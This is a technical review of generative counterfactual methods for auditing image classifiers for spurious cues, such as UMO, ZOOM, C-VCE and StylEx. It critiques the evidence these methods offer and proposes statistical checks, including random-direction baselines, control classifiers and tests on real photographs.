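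Wang and colleagues conclude that the four names after "lipstick" are also valid matches for the images. But "lip fillers" and "red hair" come from their list of misleading candidates, which they describe as incorrect for these pairs. Either these two names are wrong, or they were poor choices for the list. The example supports trusting the first name more than the others, but two image pairs are too few to show how often the first name is right.

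### How a ranking can mislead

One candidate name always scores highest, even if the direction means nothing. If the scores of 88 candidates were independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. UMO has no equivalent of the "cannot tell" answer that volunteers could give in Li and Xu's study. An auditor can add one by applying random vectors of similar strength to the same images and scoring the results. If the best name for the real direction scores no higher than the best names for the random ones, it is better to report no name. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

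In the results for other vision tasks, the three highest-scoring names for a segmentation model were "dirt road" (0.0846), "potholes/roadworks" (0.0786) and "snow-covered road" (0.0654). For a detector of facial keypoints, they were "beard" (0.0947), "elderly" (0.0754) and "missing teeth" (0.0728). The names are plausible, and the counterfactual pairs show altered roads and older faces. But a developer would respond differently to dirt roads, potholes and snow, and the gaps between the scores are hard to judge without error margins.

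The true cue may also be missing from the list. "Bangs" appears in a short sample of GPT-4's hairstyles but not in the list that Wang and colleagues print as complete. They must have used a different list for the classifier in which they planted bangs as a cue, because the name appeared in its ranking. An auditor who copied the printed list could find the right direction but have no correct name for it. The list also has five kinds of photo lighting but nothing for contrast or exposure, which two of UMO's four edit vectors for a gender classifier changed. CLIP would have to give those vectors some other name, perhaps one for skin tone.

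A dictionary-length list of candidate names fills many of these gaps, but it also makes a wrong name more likely to rank first by chance. One compromise is to have a few people describe the pairs in their own words and add those words to the candidates before scoring.

Averaging causes a less obvious problem. Because the inner product is linear, the average score for a set of pairs equals the score of their average change:

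$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\langle \Delta h, \Delta t_i \rangle\right] = \langle \mathbb{E}_x[\Delta h],\, \Delta t_i \rangle$$

So the ranking cannot show that a direction changes different images in different ways. Li and Xu found such a direction, which changes baldness in men and hair length in women. They merged the two into one attribute because people could see that both concerned the amount of hair. Suppose CLIP were used to name this direction, and "bald" scored 0.12 for the men and 0.02 for the women, while "short hair" scored 0.02 and 0.12. Both would average 0.07. A vaguer name that scored 0.08 for everyone, such as "high forehead", would rank first although it was the best match for neither group.

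An auditor can check for this by grouping pairs that change similarly in CLIP's space and naming each group separately. Grouping by the target model's original prediction is simpler and would often be enough, because edits that flip the prediction one way tend to differ from edits that flip it the other way.

### Fixing the names before the search

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes ZOOM, an earlier method from several of the researchers who built UMO. The user writes a list of attributes, and the search may edit the image only along those attributes. Every direction therefore has a name from the start, but the search cannot find a cue that the user did not think of.

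ZOOM first turns each word into a direction in StyleSpace. It computes the same kind of text difference as UMO, such as CLIP's vector for "a face with eyeglasses" minus its vector for "a face". A matrix $M$ then translates this difference into style numbers. To build the matrix, Luo and colleagues follow StyleCLIP, an earlier method for editing images with text, which alters one style channel at a time and records how CLIP's vector for the image changes. The direction for attribute $i$ is

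$$(\Delta s)_i = (M\,\Delta t_i) \odot \mathbb{1}(M\,\Delta t_i > \lambda)$$

The second factor is 1 for channels above the threshold $\lambda$ and 0 for the rest, so the direction leaves out channels with little connection to the word.

The search then looks for the best mixture of the $N$ named directions:

$$\hat{x} = G\left(s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{(\Delta s)_i}{\|(\Delta s)_i\|}\right)$$

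The search changes only the weights $w_i$, so with 19 attributes it has only 19 numbers to adjust. A positive weight adds an attribute and a negative one removes it, and a limit on the weights keeps the image from breaking down. The loss has three terms, which serve the same purposes as UMO's target, SSIM and CLIP terms. The search uses gradients, so it needs white-box access.

To compare attributes, Luo and colleagues run the search along one direction at a time and record how far the prediction moves:

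$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\right|$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the image after the search edits only attribute $i$. If adding bangs raises the probability of "young" from 0.3 to 0.7 on one face, and removing them lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 on another, the sensitivity is 0.4, whereas a signed average would be zero. ZOOM can therefore detect an attribute that it must add to some images and remove from others, while an average of UMO's scores could hide it. An ordinary eyeglasses classifier was sensitive to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows and glasses occupy the same part of the face.

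Luo and colleagues scale the sensitivities before plotting them as a histogram, so even a robust model's histogram has a tallest bar. An auditor needs the unscaled values to judge whether any attribute matters much.

The choice of words strongly affects what ZOOM finds. Luo and colleagues started with five attributes (bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose), then added others and measured the flip rate for two classifiers when the search could combine all the listed attributes.

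| List of attributes | Perceived age, flip rate % | Big lips, flip rate % |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 61.95 | 83.47 |
| Beard added | 72.08 | 90.07 |
| Smiling added | 87.47 | 96.27 |
| Lipstick added | 90.96 | 94.07 |
| Same list, more search steps | 92.91 | 94.87 |

With the first five attributes, the search failed on 38 per cent of the images for the age classifier. The list lacked attributes that affected the classifier, so this result could have made the classifier look more robust than it was. The last column also shows that the search does not always find the best mixture. Adding lipstick lowered the flip rate for big lips by about two points, although a search could always match the earlier result by giving lipstick a weight of zero. A low flip rate is therefore a reason to extend the list and search for longer before drawing any conclusion about the model.

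The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than the choice of attributes. Luo and colleagues tried four prompt wordings for the age classifier, such as "a picture of a person with" and "a portrait of a person with", and got similar sensitivities.

A name fixed in advance can still be wrong if the edit changes something else. To check this, Luo and colleagues edited 1,000 images along each attribute and used CLIP to measure the change in all the listed attributes. The intended attribute usually changed most. However, CLIP also supplied the directions, so this check may miss CLIP's own errors. A comparison with AttGAN, a generator trained on 15 labelled attributes, suggests that ZOOM's edits also change other attributes to some extent. For an age classifier that relied on bangs, the measured sensitivity to other attributes was lower with AttGAN than with ZOOM. Luo and colleagues think this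 is probably because AttGAN separates attributes better.

They also asked 34 people, in two groups, about the edited images. When telling edited images from real ones, the groups scored 62 and 72 per cent for faces and 51 per cent each for animals, where guessing would give 50. At least 88 per cent of answers in every group agreed that the edit had kept the true class. These results support the quality of the images, but they didn't ask anyone to name the change, so the study provides no evidence that an edit labelled "pale skin" looks like pale skin to people.

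### Names built into the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the names into a diffusion model. Its method, C-VCE, puts a concept bottleneck in the middle of the U-Net. At each denoising step, the first half of the U-Net produces an internal vector $h_{pre}$. A small classifier uses this vector to compute a list $c$ of probabilities for labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". Another small network combines $c$ with $h_{pre}$ into a new vector, which the second half of the U-Net uses to predict the noise. Training rewards both accurate noise prediction and correct concepts.

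To make an edit, the user replaces $c$ with a list $c'$ in which the chosen concept is switched on or off:

$$h_{post} = f_e(c', h_{pre})$$

A mask based on a classifier's gradients limits the change to relevant parts of the image. When adding smiles to CelebA faces, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9 per cent. L-DVCE, which steers the image with a classifier's gradients instead, reached 99.8 per cent but changed the pixels more. It also damaged the face so badly that a face detector failed in 3.8 per cent of images, against 2.4 per cent for C-VCE. A separate classifier determined whether each edit had succeeded, so the flip rates measure control over the image. To diagnose a target model, an auditor would have to switch each concept and record that model's response.

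The named switches are less independent than they look. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA, C-VCE's flip rate was 1.3 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for L-DVCE. They regard C-VCE's low rate as an advantage, because it preserves the correlations in its training data, while L-DVCE pasted facial hair onto the faces and left visible artefacts.

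This is a serious drawback for diagnosis. An auditor who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on beards needs a picture in which the beard changes but the gender does not. The stronger the correlation between the two in the generator's training data, the less likely C-VCE is to produce that picture. If the target model learned from the same data, the generator will fail on the combinations that would expose the model's spurious correlations.

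An edit named for one attribute can also change attributes correlated with it. When Oueslati and colleagues switched a face to male, C-VCE kept the long hair, because CelebA contains long-haired men, but removed the make-up. A classifier that responded only to make-up would therefore appear to respond to the concept "male".

### Asking a vision-language model

CLIP can only score words it is given. A vision-language model takes images as input and responds in sentences, so it could describe the difference between the images in a counterfactual pair without a list of candidates. This would solve the problem of names missing from the list, provided the model detects the change.

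Recent tests give reasons for doubt. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models yes-or-no questions about images of familiar subjects, such as whether a puma had four legs. All five were right about every original image. On altered images, such as a puma with five legs, they were right only 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked 16 models to count parts of a subject, such as a rabbit's ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Most wrong answers gave the usual number for the subject. The models' internal activations contained part of the evidence needed to answer correctly, but the models did not use it.

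Showing both images at once is closer to the naming task, but it does not reliably solve the problem. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models received the original and altered images together, with neutral labels, and compared a specified attribute. Error rates stayed high in several domains. The second image helped least for questions about whether an object was present, possibly because the object's presence in the original strengthened the models' bias toward reporting it in both.

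These three tests specified which attribute the models should examine. Naming an unknown change is harder in that respect, because the model must also find which attribute changed. On the other hand, the tests used images that contradict common knowledge, such as extra legs, while an edit that adds a smile does not. Accuracy on a rabbit's ears is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy on smiles or lipstick.

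An auditor can measure how accurately the vision-language model names changes by first testing it on control pairs. ZOOM can produce pairs with a known change, once people have confirmed that the edit matches its name. Some pairs should contain the same image twice, to test whether the model reports a difference when there is none. The auditor should also show each pair in both orders, because a model that reports an added smile in one order should report a removed smile in the other.

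## Checking that the model really relies on the attribute

An auditor who reports that a gender classifier relies on smiling makes three claims: the edit changes the prediction, the smile is the part of the edit that changes it, and smiling is not part of what the label means. The search supports only the first claim, because it measures only how the target model responds to whole edited images.

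An edit can change a classifier's prediction without showing that the classifier relies on the intended attribute, or that the attribute is spurious. Suppose an edit gives a dog pointed ears and a cat-or-dog classifier now labels it a cat. The edit may also have changed the fur around the ears, so the ears may not be the cause. Even if they are, pointed ears are a reasonable feature for the classifier to use, since nearly all cats have them and many dogs don't. The classifier may mislabel some German shepherds because it relies too heavily on this relevant feature. If it relied on collars instead, it would have learned a spurious correlation.

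Li and Xu state the causal claim precisely. An attribute $b$ other than the target attribute is biased if

$$P(\hat{t} \mid I(b=b_1)) \neq P(\hat{t} \mid I(b=b_2))$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the classifier's prediction and the two images differ only in $b$. This definition treats the ears and the collar alike, because it asks only whether the prediction changes. Whether the reliance is spurious depends on the meaning of the label and on where people will use the model, so a person has to decide it. Snow is fair evidence of a ski resort but poor evidence of a wolf.

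The definition is hard to satisfy because the images must differ only in $b$. If a row of images varies in two attributes, people can't tell which one is the cause, as Li and Xu point out. Naming the direction doesn't identify the cause, because UMO's matching score is computed without the target model. If an edit removes a smile and narrows the jaw, "smiling" gets the same score whether the classifier responded to the mouth or the jaw.

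### What the planted biases confirm

Wang and colleagues tested UMO's diagnoses on three classifiers with planted biases. The eyeglasses and age classifiers had the same imbalance as the gender classifier with the smile bias, with 10,000 images to 100 in each class. UMO then analysed 1,000 counterfactual pairs per classifier.

| Target model | Planted cue | Rank in UMO's list |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | Smiling | 1 |
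| Eyeglasses | Lipstick | 1 |
| Perceived age | Bangs | 2, after "brown hair" |

This is unlikely to be luck. If UMO picked names at random from a list of 100, it would rank the planted cue first for at least two of the three classifiers about once in 3,400 attempts. UMO also doesn't give the same answer for every face classifier, since the top-ranked name varied.

But these were easy cases, because the planted link held for 99 per cent of the training images. Wang and colleagues did not try weaker links, which are probably more common in real data. Three classifiers are also too few to estimate how often the method would miss a cue.

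More importantly, they don't report a control classifier trained on balanced data, so we don't know where "smiling" would rank for a gender classifier trained on equal numbers of smiling men and smiling women. If it still came first, the ranking would reflect the generator or CLIP. The same work forms the first half of Wang's (2024) master's thesis, *Vision Model Diagnosis and Improvement Via Large Pretrained Models*, whose table of contents lists the same experiments and no such control.

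Luo and colleagues came closer with ZOOM, publishing sensitivity histograms for both normally trained classifiers and four with planted biases. In the histograms for those four, the planted attribute had the highest bar. But the normally trained face classifiers had learned from unmodified CelebA, which has its own correlations, so they are not a clean control for a bias in faces.

Rodríguez and colleagues ran DiVE's edits on an unbiased smile classifier as well as on the biased one, which gave them a baseline that UMO lacks.

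### The brown-hair result

Wang and colleagues defend ranking "brown hair" above "bangs" by pointing out that 85.82 per cent of brown-haired faces in CelebA are labelled "young". They call this a strong spurious correlation that UMO uncovered.

The figure of 86 per cent for brown-haired faces means little without the share of all faces labelled young, which *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) puts at around 77 per cent. Brown-haired faces are therefore about nine percentage points more likely than faces overall to be labelled young. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) lists about one brown-haired face for every four others, which implies that about 75 per cent of the others are labelled young. The difference between 86 and 75 per cent is real but modest.

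The target model's training set also did not have these proportions, because half of its 20,200 images showed young people and half did not. In the whole of CelebA, the odds that a face is young are 77 to 23, or 3.3. Among brown-haired faces they are 85.82 to 14.18, or 6.1, so brown hair multiplies the odds by about 1.8. In a training set with even odds, about 64 per cent of brown-haired faces would therefore be young, provided that hair colour in each half of the set followed the proportions in CelebA as a whole. Among faces with bangs, 99 per cent were young.

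Brown hair was therefore somewhat useful to the classifier, but bangs were far more useful. The defence explains why brown hair could be on the list, but not why it ranked first.

There may be a simpler explanation, because the matching score doesn't measure how much each part of an edit affects the prediction. Adding bangs puts more hair in the picture, and if the hair is brown, CLIP may respond more strongly to the colour than to the style. The edit may also have turned grey hair brown. Grey hair is a real sign of age, so a classifier of perceived age that responds to it is using relevant evidence. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

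In the ZOOM experiments, Luo and colleagues planted the same cue in an age classifier, and bangs had the largest effect on the prediction with both StyleGAN and AttGAN. Brown hair was one of AttGAN's 15 attributes, so if the AttGAN histogram covered all of them, brown hair had less effect than bangs. An auditor could combine the two methods by taking UMO's leading attributes and editing each one separately to see which ones change the prediction.

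Wang and colleagues also use the composition of CelebA to check two classifiers trained on the full dataset, one for perceived age and one for perceived gender. They report that the ten best-matching CelebA attributes for each classifier all have imbalanced distributions. For example, most faces with rosy cheeks, brown hair or a necklace are labelled "young". But about 77 per cent of all faces have that label, so most faces with an unrelated attribute would have it too.

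The check on gender is even weaker. Straight hair, narrow eyes and black hair were evenly divided between men and women, but Wang and colleagues still count them as imbalanced because most men lack them. Nearly every uncommon attribute would count as imbalanced by that standard. Only about a quarter of CelebA faces have black hair and about a fifth have straight hair, according to the ratios in *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification*.

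A stricter check would compare the share of men among faces with and without the attribute. Many CelebA attributes would pass. *Attention IoU* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 13 CelebA attributes are extremely imbalanced by gender expression.

### Agreement between methods

Wang and colleagues also ran ZOOM on the cat-or-dog classifier that UMO had diagnosed with two generators. ZOOM confirmed the eye colours, vertical pupils, dark fur and pointed ears, but not the long whiskers or collars, which both UMO runs had reported.

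Two random selections of six names from UMO's 88 candidates would share 0.4 names on average, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent diagnoses would be, because all three rely on CLIP, both to connect words with edits and to check whether the animal's class has changed. If CLIP tends to match any cat-like change with "vertical pupils", the methods will agree on vertical pupils whatever the classifier uses. The result shows that the diagnosis is repeatable, which is necessary for it to be correct but not sufficient.

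Most of the shared attributes are also poor candidates for a spurious correlation. Luo and colleagues describe green eyes and vertical pupils as traits of cats that rarely appear in photographs of dogs, and a person might use them to tell the animals apart. Dark fur is a more doubtful cue, because both species can have it. The collar is a better candidate, because wearing one does not make an animal a dog or a cat. But it is one of the two attributes that ZOOM did not confirm, and Wang and colleagues report no further test of it. Photographs of the same cats with and without collars would be enough to test whether the model relies on it.

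### Distance from the true direction

Li and Xu checked the direction itself rather than its name, by measuring its cosine similarity to the direction of the cue they had planted in image datasets of toys (SmallNORB) and shapes (dSprites).

The paper describes 480 experimental settings, each a combination of target attribute, biased attribute and generator. SmallNORB has four attributes and dSprites has five, which give 12 and 20 ordered pairs. With five generators per pair, that makes 160 combinations. The 480 probably counts each combination once for each of the three methods compared.

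The full method's average cosines, 0.23 on SmallNORB and 0.17 on dSprites, were no better than chance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

or about 0.26 for these generators, which have 10 dimensions.

Li and Xu prefer another measure, the cosine with the true cue minus the cosine with the target attribute. Their method scored 0.12 and 0.05 on this measure, while most baseline results were slightly below zero. But a search can raise this score just by avoiding the target attribute. A method that kept its cosine with the target as low as theirs (0.10 and 0.13) and otherwise chose at random would score about 0.16 and 0.13. The scores therefore show that their constraint works, but not that the search moves towards the cue.

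A stronger planted link should also be easier to find. Li and Xu varied the share of SmallNORB training images that followed the link and obtained these cosines:

| Share of images following the link | Cosine with the true cue |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.25 |

They conclude that a stronger skew makes the cue easier to discover. However, the standard deviation across the 60 settings was 0.18 or 0.19, so the average is uncertain by about 0.02 either way, which is as much as the whole increase. The row for 50 per cent, where there is no planted link, is missing. If the result there were also 0.23, that number would not be evidence about the bias.

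The face averages are lower, at 0.06 for a gender classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for one trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs. Both are still above 0.035, the average for random directions in StyleGAN's 512-dimensional latent space. The table also shows how often a random direction would match the reference direction at least as well, calculated from the normal approximation.

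| Classifier's training data | Generator's training data | Cosine | Random directions that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA-HQ | 0.07 | 11% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.05 | 26% |
| FFHQ | CelebA-HQ | 0.28 | Fewer than one in a million |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | 0.06 | 17% |

The FFHQ average of 0.17 combines one clear success with one result that could easily be due to chance. When Li and Xu repeated the search from three random starting points with the FFHQ generator, the average cosine was 0.08 for both classifiers. This is more than twice the chance level, so the search may be recovering part of the reference direction, but a cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

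The reference direction for faces is also uncertain, because nobody had planted a bias in these classifiers. Li and Xu considered age, smiling, glasses and pose, and used whichever moved the gender prediction most as the "pseudo-ground-truth". The strongest cue might be hair length, which was not one of the four, and a search that correctly found it would then get a low score.

In every setting except one, the cosines are weak evidence that the search recovers the cue a classifier depends on. Low cosines don't prove that the method fails, since a direction with a low cosine can still visibly change the planted attribute, as it did for the car that became a plane, but that is a judgement about what the images show.

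### Correlations inside the generator

A generator learns the correlations in its training photographs. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* warns that a generative model will probably reflect any imbalance in its data, and *Attention IoU* attributes both biased generated images and biased classifiers to flaws in CelebA. A diagnosis can therefore identify a cue that the target model doesn't use.

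Suppose women smile more often than men in the generator's training images. A direction that adds a smile may then also soften the jaw slightly. A gender classifier that ignores mouths would respond to the jaw. But both people and CLIP would label the direction as a smile, because the smile is easier to see. UMO's CLIP term and the orthogonality penalty discourage such unintended changes but don't measure how much of them remains.

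The same problem affects ordinary test photographs, and a method for dealing with it predates most of the searches. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) starts from a well-known benchmark of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa. Three commercial systems misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women more often than that of other groups. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark had short hair, so hair length and skin colour varied together, and the photographs alone could not show which caused the errors.

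Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore generated faces in which they could vary one attribute at a time. They sampled codes from StyleGAN2 and asked people to score each image for attributes such as age, skin tone and hair length. They then fitted a linear model to the codes and scores to find a direction for each attribute. They used human scores because a classifier's biases would affect the directions.

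They then generated "transects", rows or grids of matched faces. In a two-dimensional transect, hair length might change from left to right and skin tone from top to bottom, while the rest of the face stays as constant as the generator allows. They also orthogonalised the directions to reduce unwanted changes.

This still doesn't separate the attributes perfectly. Li and Xu tried the same orthogonalisation on their toy datasets and found that attributes continued to vary together. Balakrishnan and colleagues allowed for imperfect separation by having people annotate the finished transects too. They used those annotations as the correct labels and to adjust for attributes that had changed by accident.

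Annotation can show that a direction was misnamed. Suppose a direction called "longer hair" flips the prediction for 20 of 100 faces, and annotators find that make-up also changed in 40 of the pairs. The prediction flipped in 18 of those 40, compared with 2 of the 60 in which only the hair changed. The flip rate is 45 per cent when make-up changed and about 3 per cent when it did not, so the original name was wrong.

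If the annotators score the size of each change, the auditor can fit

$$\Delta f_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta h_i + \beta_2 \Delta m_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in the classifier's score for pair $i$, $\Delta h_i$ the change in hair length, $\Delta m_i$ the change in make-up and $\varepsilon_i$ the remainder. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the effect of hair length at a fixed amount of make-up. The estimate is useless if hair and make-up always change together, because no pair then shows the effect of one alone. It also misses anything the annotators were not asked about, such as the jaw.

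Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and tested them for bias in two ways. The ordinary test on photographs indicated biases by gender and skin colour, whereas the transects indicated biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. A developer who read only the first result might collect more photographs of dark-skinned women when the model needed more photographs of women with short hair.

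The higher error rates for dark-skinned women in the photograph benchmark were real, whatever caused them, so the experiment does not disprove that finding. The generated faces also have limits, since StyleGAN2 produced mostly Caucasian-looking faces by default. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that their use of human annotations only partially corrected this.

### A checking procedure

The following checks are ordered from least to most work. Suppose UMO has named "smiling" as the attribute for a gender classifier that seems to treat a smile as a sign that the person is male. All results in this example are hypothetical.

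**Random directions.** The auditor draws 99 random directions and scales them to change the images about as much as the direction under test, as measured, for example, by perceptual distance. The auditor then applies all 100 directions to images that the search did not use. Suppose the direction under test flips 60 per cent of the predictions and the random ones flip between 1 and 9 per cent. A direction no different from the random ones would flip the most predictions in only 1 of 100 trials. The test is easy to pass because the search chose the direction for its effect on predictions, but the auditor can drop any direction that fails.

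Next, the auditor trains a control classifier of the same design on data in which smiling is equally common among men and women. Matching the size of the planted-bias experiment would take 5,050 images of each of the four combinations. The images need labels for smiling, but the auditor now has to label only the attribute identified in the diagnosis.

If the same edits flip 12 per cent of the control's predictions, the difference of 48 points is good evidence that the correlation in the training data matters. If they flip 55 per cent, both classifiers are probably responding to something else in the edit, such as the jaw. Training several copies of each classifier helps, since random differences in training also affect flip rates. The auditor should then repeat the whole search on the control to see whether "smiling" falls in the ranking.

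An outside auditor may have neither the training data nor the means to train a comparable model. The auditor could instead use another public classifier for the same task, but it may have learned the same correlation.

The auditor repeats the diagnosis with a second generator that has a different architecture and was trained on different photographs. Changing only the architecture is not enough, because two generators trained on the same faces can learn the same link between smiles and jaws. Li and Xu obtained cosines of 0.28 and 0.06 for the same FFHQ classifier with generators trained on different data, so results from one generator can be misleading about how well a method works. People should name the changes this time, so that the two diagnoses don't both depend on CLIP.

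**Real photographs.** The final check uses no generator. The auditor collects photographs of 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling men, chosen without looking at the classifier's predictions. The classifier mislabels 28 of the unsmiling men and 3 of the smiling men, a gap of 25 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of photographs, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the gap is

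$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here the square root is 0.048, so the interval runs from about 16 to 34 points. The gap is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many photographs.

Unsmiling faces might simply be harder to classify, and photographs of women can test this. If the classifier treats a smile as male, it should make more errors on smiling women than on unsmiling women, whereas the opposite should happen if unsmiling faces are harder in general. Suppose it mislabels 24 of 100 smiling women and 4 of 100 unsmiling ones. This reverses the pattern in men, as the diagnosis predicts.

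The combinations needed for this check are often the hardest to find. With 20 photographs per group, 6 errors in one group and 1 in the other would give the same gap of 25 points, but the interval would run from about 3 to 47 points, and the formula for the interval is unreliable with so few errors. Delzer and Bender found the same problem in validation sets, which had too few images from minority groups to choose reliably between models.

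Testing many attributes also raises the risk of a false positive. If an auditor runs independent tests on ten attributes that have no effect, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one 95 per cent interval will exclude zero. The auditor can reduce this risk by using a wider interval for each attribute, or by confirming any positive result on new photographs.

In real photographs, smiling may also be correlated with other attributes, which is the problem Balakrishnan and colleagues set out to solve. The unsmiling men may be older, or more of them may come from passport photographs with harsh lighting. Matching the groups for age and lighting rules out only those two explanations. If people can change the cue at will, as they can a smile, the auditor can photograph the same men twice, smiling and unsmiling, with the same camera and lights. If the classifier then changes its answer for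 many of them, the smile is almost certainly responsible.

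## How much can be found without a human-written test set

An auditor can check a cue on real photographs only after suspecting it. The searches are meant to find these suspect cues, and Wang and colleagues write that UMO diagnoses a model "without any human intervention". Nobody labels images or types in attributes while UMO runs, but people make several choices beforehand, and each can keep it from finding some cues.

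### The choices people still make

The generator's training data probably matter most. Li and Xu acknowledge that these images determine which attributes a search can cover, and they suggest using either the classifier's own training images or a larger, more varied unlabelled collection. Each option has a drawback. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A generator trained on X-rays from other hospitals will not reproduce the marker. A generator trained on the classifier's own images can reproduce it, but perhaps only together with everything else typical of that hospital's X-rays.

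UMO also needs the names of the classes, because CLIP uses them to check that an edit has kept the true class. If the user enters only "cat" and "dog", an edit that turns a cat into something like a fox passes the check as long as the image still matches "cat" much better than "dog". If the user adds "fox" to the list, the same edit may fail, and the search must then find another.

GPT-4 supplies the attribute names, but a person writes the request. For faces, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 that the images came from CelebA and ruled out yes-or-no questions. Their published list has 18 hairstyles but only four backgrounds (indoor, outdoor, neutral and busy). If a classifier relied on a photo agency's logo in the corner of the images, UMO might learn to add the logo but could not name it.

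The user also sets the number of edit vectors, while Li and Xu's method returns one direction per run. Someone then has to choose how many names to report. Wang and colleagues report five for each classifier with a planted bias but only three for each of their other vision tasks, so readers can't tell whether the fourth name was the important one in those tasks.

After the run, a person still has to decide whether each cue is legitimate. The results on roads, landmarks and rooms show that, outside face classification, this is harder than it sounds.

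### Roads, facial landmarks and bedrooms

For road scenes, Wang and colleagues diagnosed a public segmentation model that outlines cars. UMO's top-ranked name was "dirt road". Nobody had planted a bias in this model, so there is no known answer to compare the name with. The evidence is the ranking and pictures in which the predicted outline changes along with the road. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the outlines worsened on average.

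If the result is correct, it shows a clear fault, because a car on a dirt road is still a car. But an edit that turns asphalt into dirt may also dull the paint or blur the tyres, and the matching score cannot separate the effects of these changes. An auditor could resolve this with labelled photographs of cars on both surfaces. The usual measure of accuracy divides the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area they cover. If the average were 0.88 on asphalt and 0.70 on dirt, for similar cars in similar light, the road surface would be a strong candidate for the cause.

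The keypoint result is harder to interpret. The leading name was "beard", and the detector was trained on FITYMI, a set of computer-generated faces. A beard covers the chin and jaw, so people would also find those landmarks harder to place. The detector may therefore have no spurious correlation and perform worse only because the beard hides part of the face. A developer would still want to know about this weakness, but the remedy might be to add more bearded faces to the training data rather than to remove a misleading cue.

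The edit may also have moved the real landmarks. UMO rewards any change that shifts the detector's output towards a random transformation of the keypoints, and an edit that lengthens the jaw would do this even if the detector were accurate. The CLIP term doesn't prevent such an edit, because a face with a longer jaw is still a face. Suppose the detector's chin point moves by 12 pixels, and human annotations of the edited image show that the chin itself moved by 10. The detector has then followed the face almost correctly, but without the annotations the 12-pixel shift would look like a failure.

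Li and Xu applied their method to standard classifiers of objects and scenes, using generators that each draw one category. They report these changes:

| Category | Change that moved the classifier's confidence |
|---|---|
| Cat | Shade of the fur |
| Tower | Whether it is the Eiffel Tower |
| Conference room | Layout |
| Bedroom | Number of beds |
| Bridge | Buildings in the background |

Only the buildings behind the bridge resemble the classic spurious cue, which lies outside the object. The Eiffel Tower is a tower, so a classifier whose confidence differs between it and other towers has probably learned from an uneven selection of towers. The number of beds might even be fair evidence, since a room with six beds may be a dormitory. A scene classifier with a separate dormitory class should be less confident in "bedroom" for such a room. All of these still count as biased attributes under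 Li and Xu's definition.

These searches may also have missed cues that the same method could have found. Li and Xu ran the searches in the space of StyleGAN's random input codes, where they had earlier missed the hair direction on faces, and they don't report searching W space.

### What doctors made of the cues

Medical images offer a better test of whether a search can find something unexpected, since specialists already know many of the signs that a classifier ought to use. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. They showed the strongest attributes to a panel of engineers, social scientists and two clinicians (an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the X-rays). The table gives some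 of the panel's interpretations.

| The classifier predicts | Attribute that changes the prediction | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels on the surface of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker and denser eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for the patient's sex |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably an effect of which patients stayed in the screening programme |
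| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a new sign, linked to glands in the eyelid |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left ventricle of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Exposure of the image | Probably a difference between bedside and standard X-rays |

The known signs work as a positive control, showing that the search can recover features that doctors use without having them specified in advance. Eyeliner is the clearest spurious cue. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. A classifier that relies on make-up would fail if patients removed it before the photograph. Lang and colleagues conclude that this problem would need to be fixed before such a model was considered for use.

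The pale ring shows that an interpretation can require detailed knowledge of the data. The ring and high blood sugar both usually become more common with age, so a thicker ring should have raised the prediction, but it lowered it. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were therefore healthier than usual. Neither CLIP nor a list of attribute names contains information about the programme's referrals.

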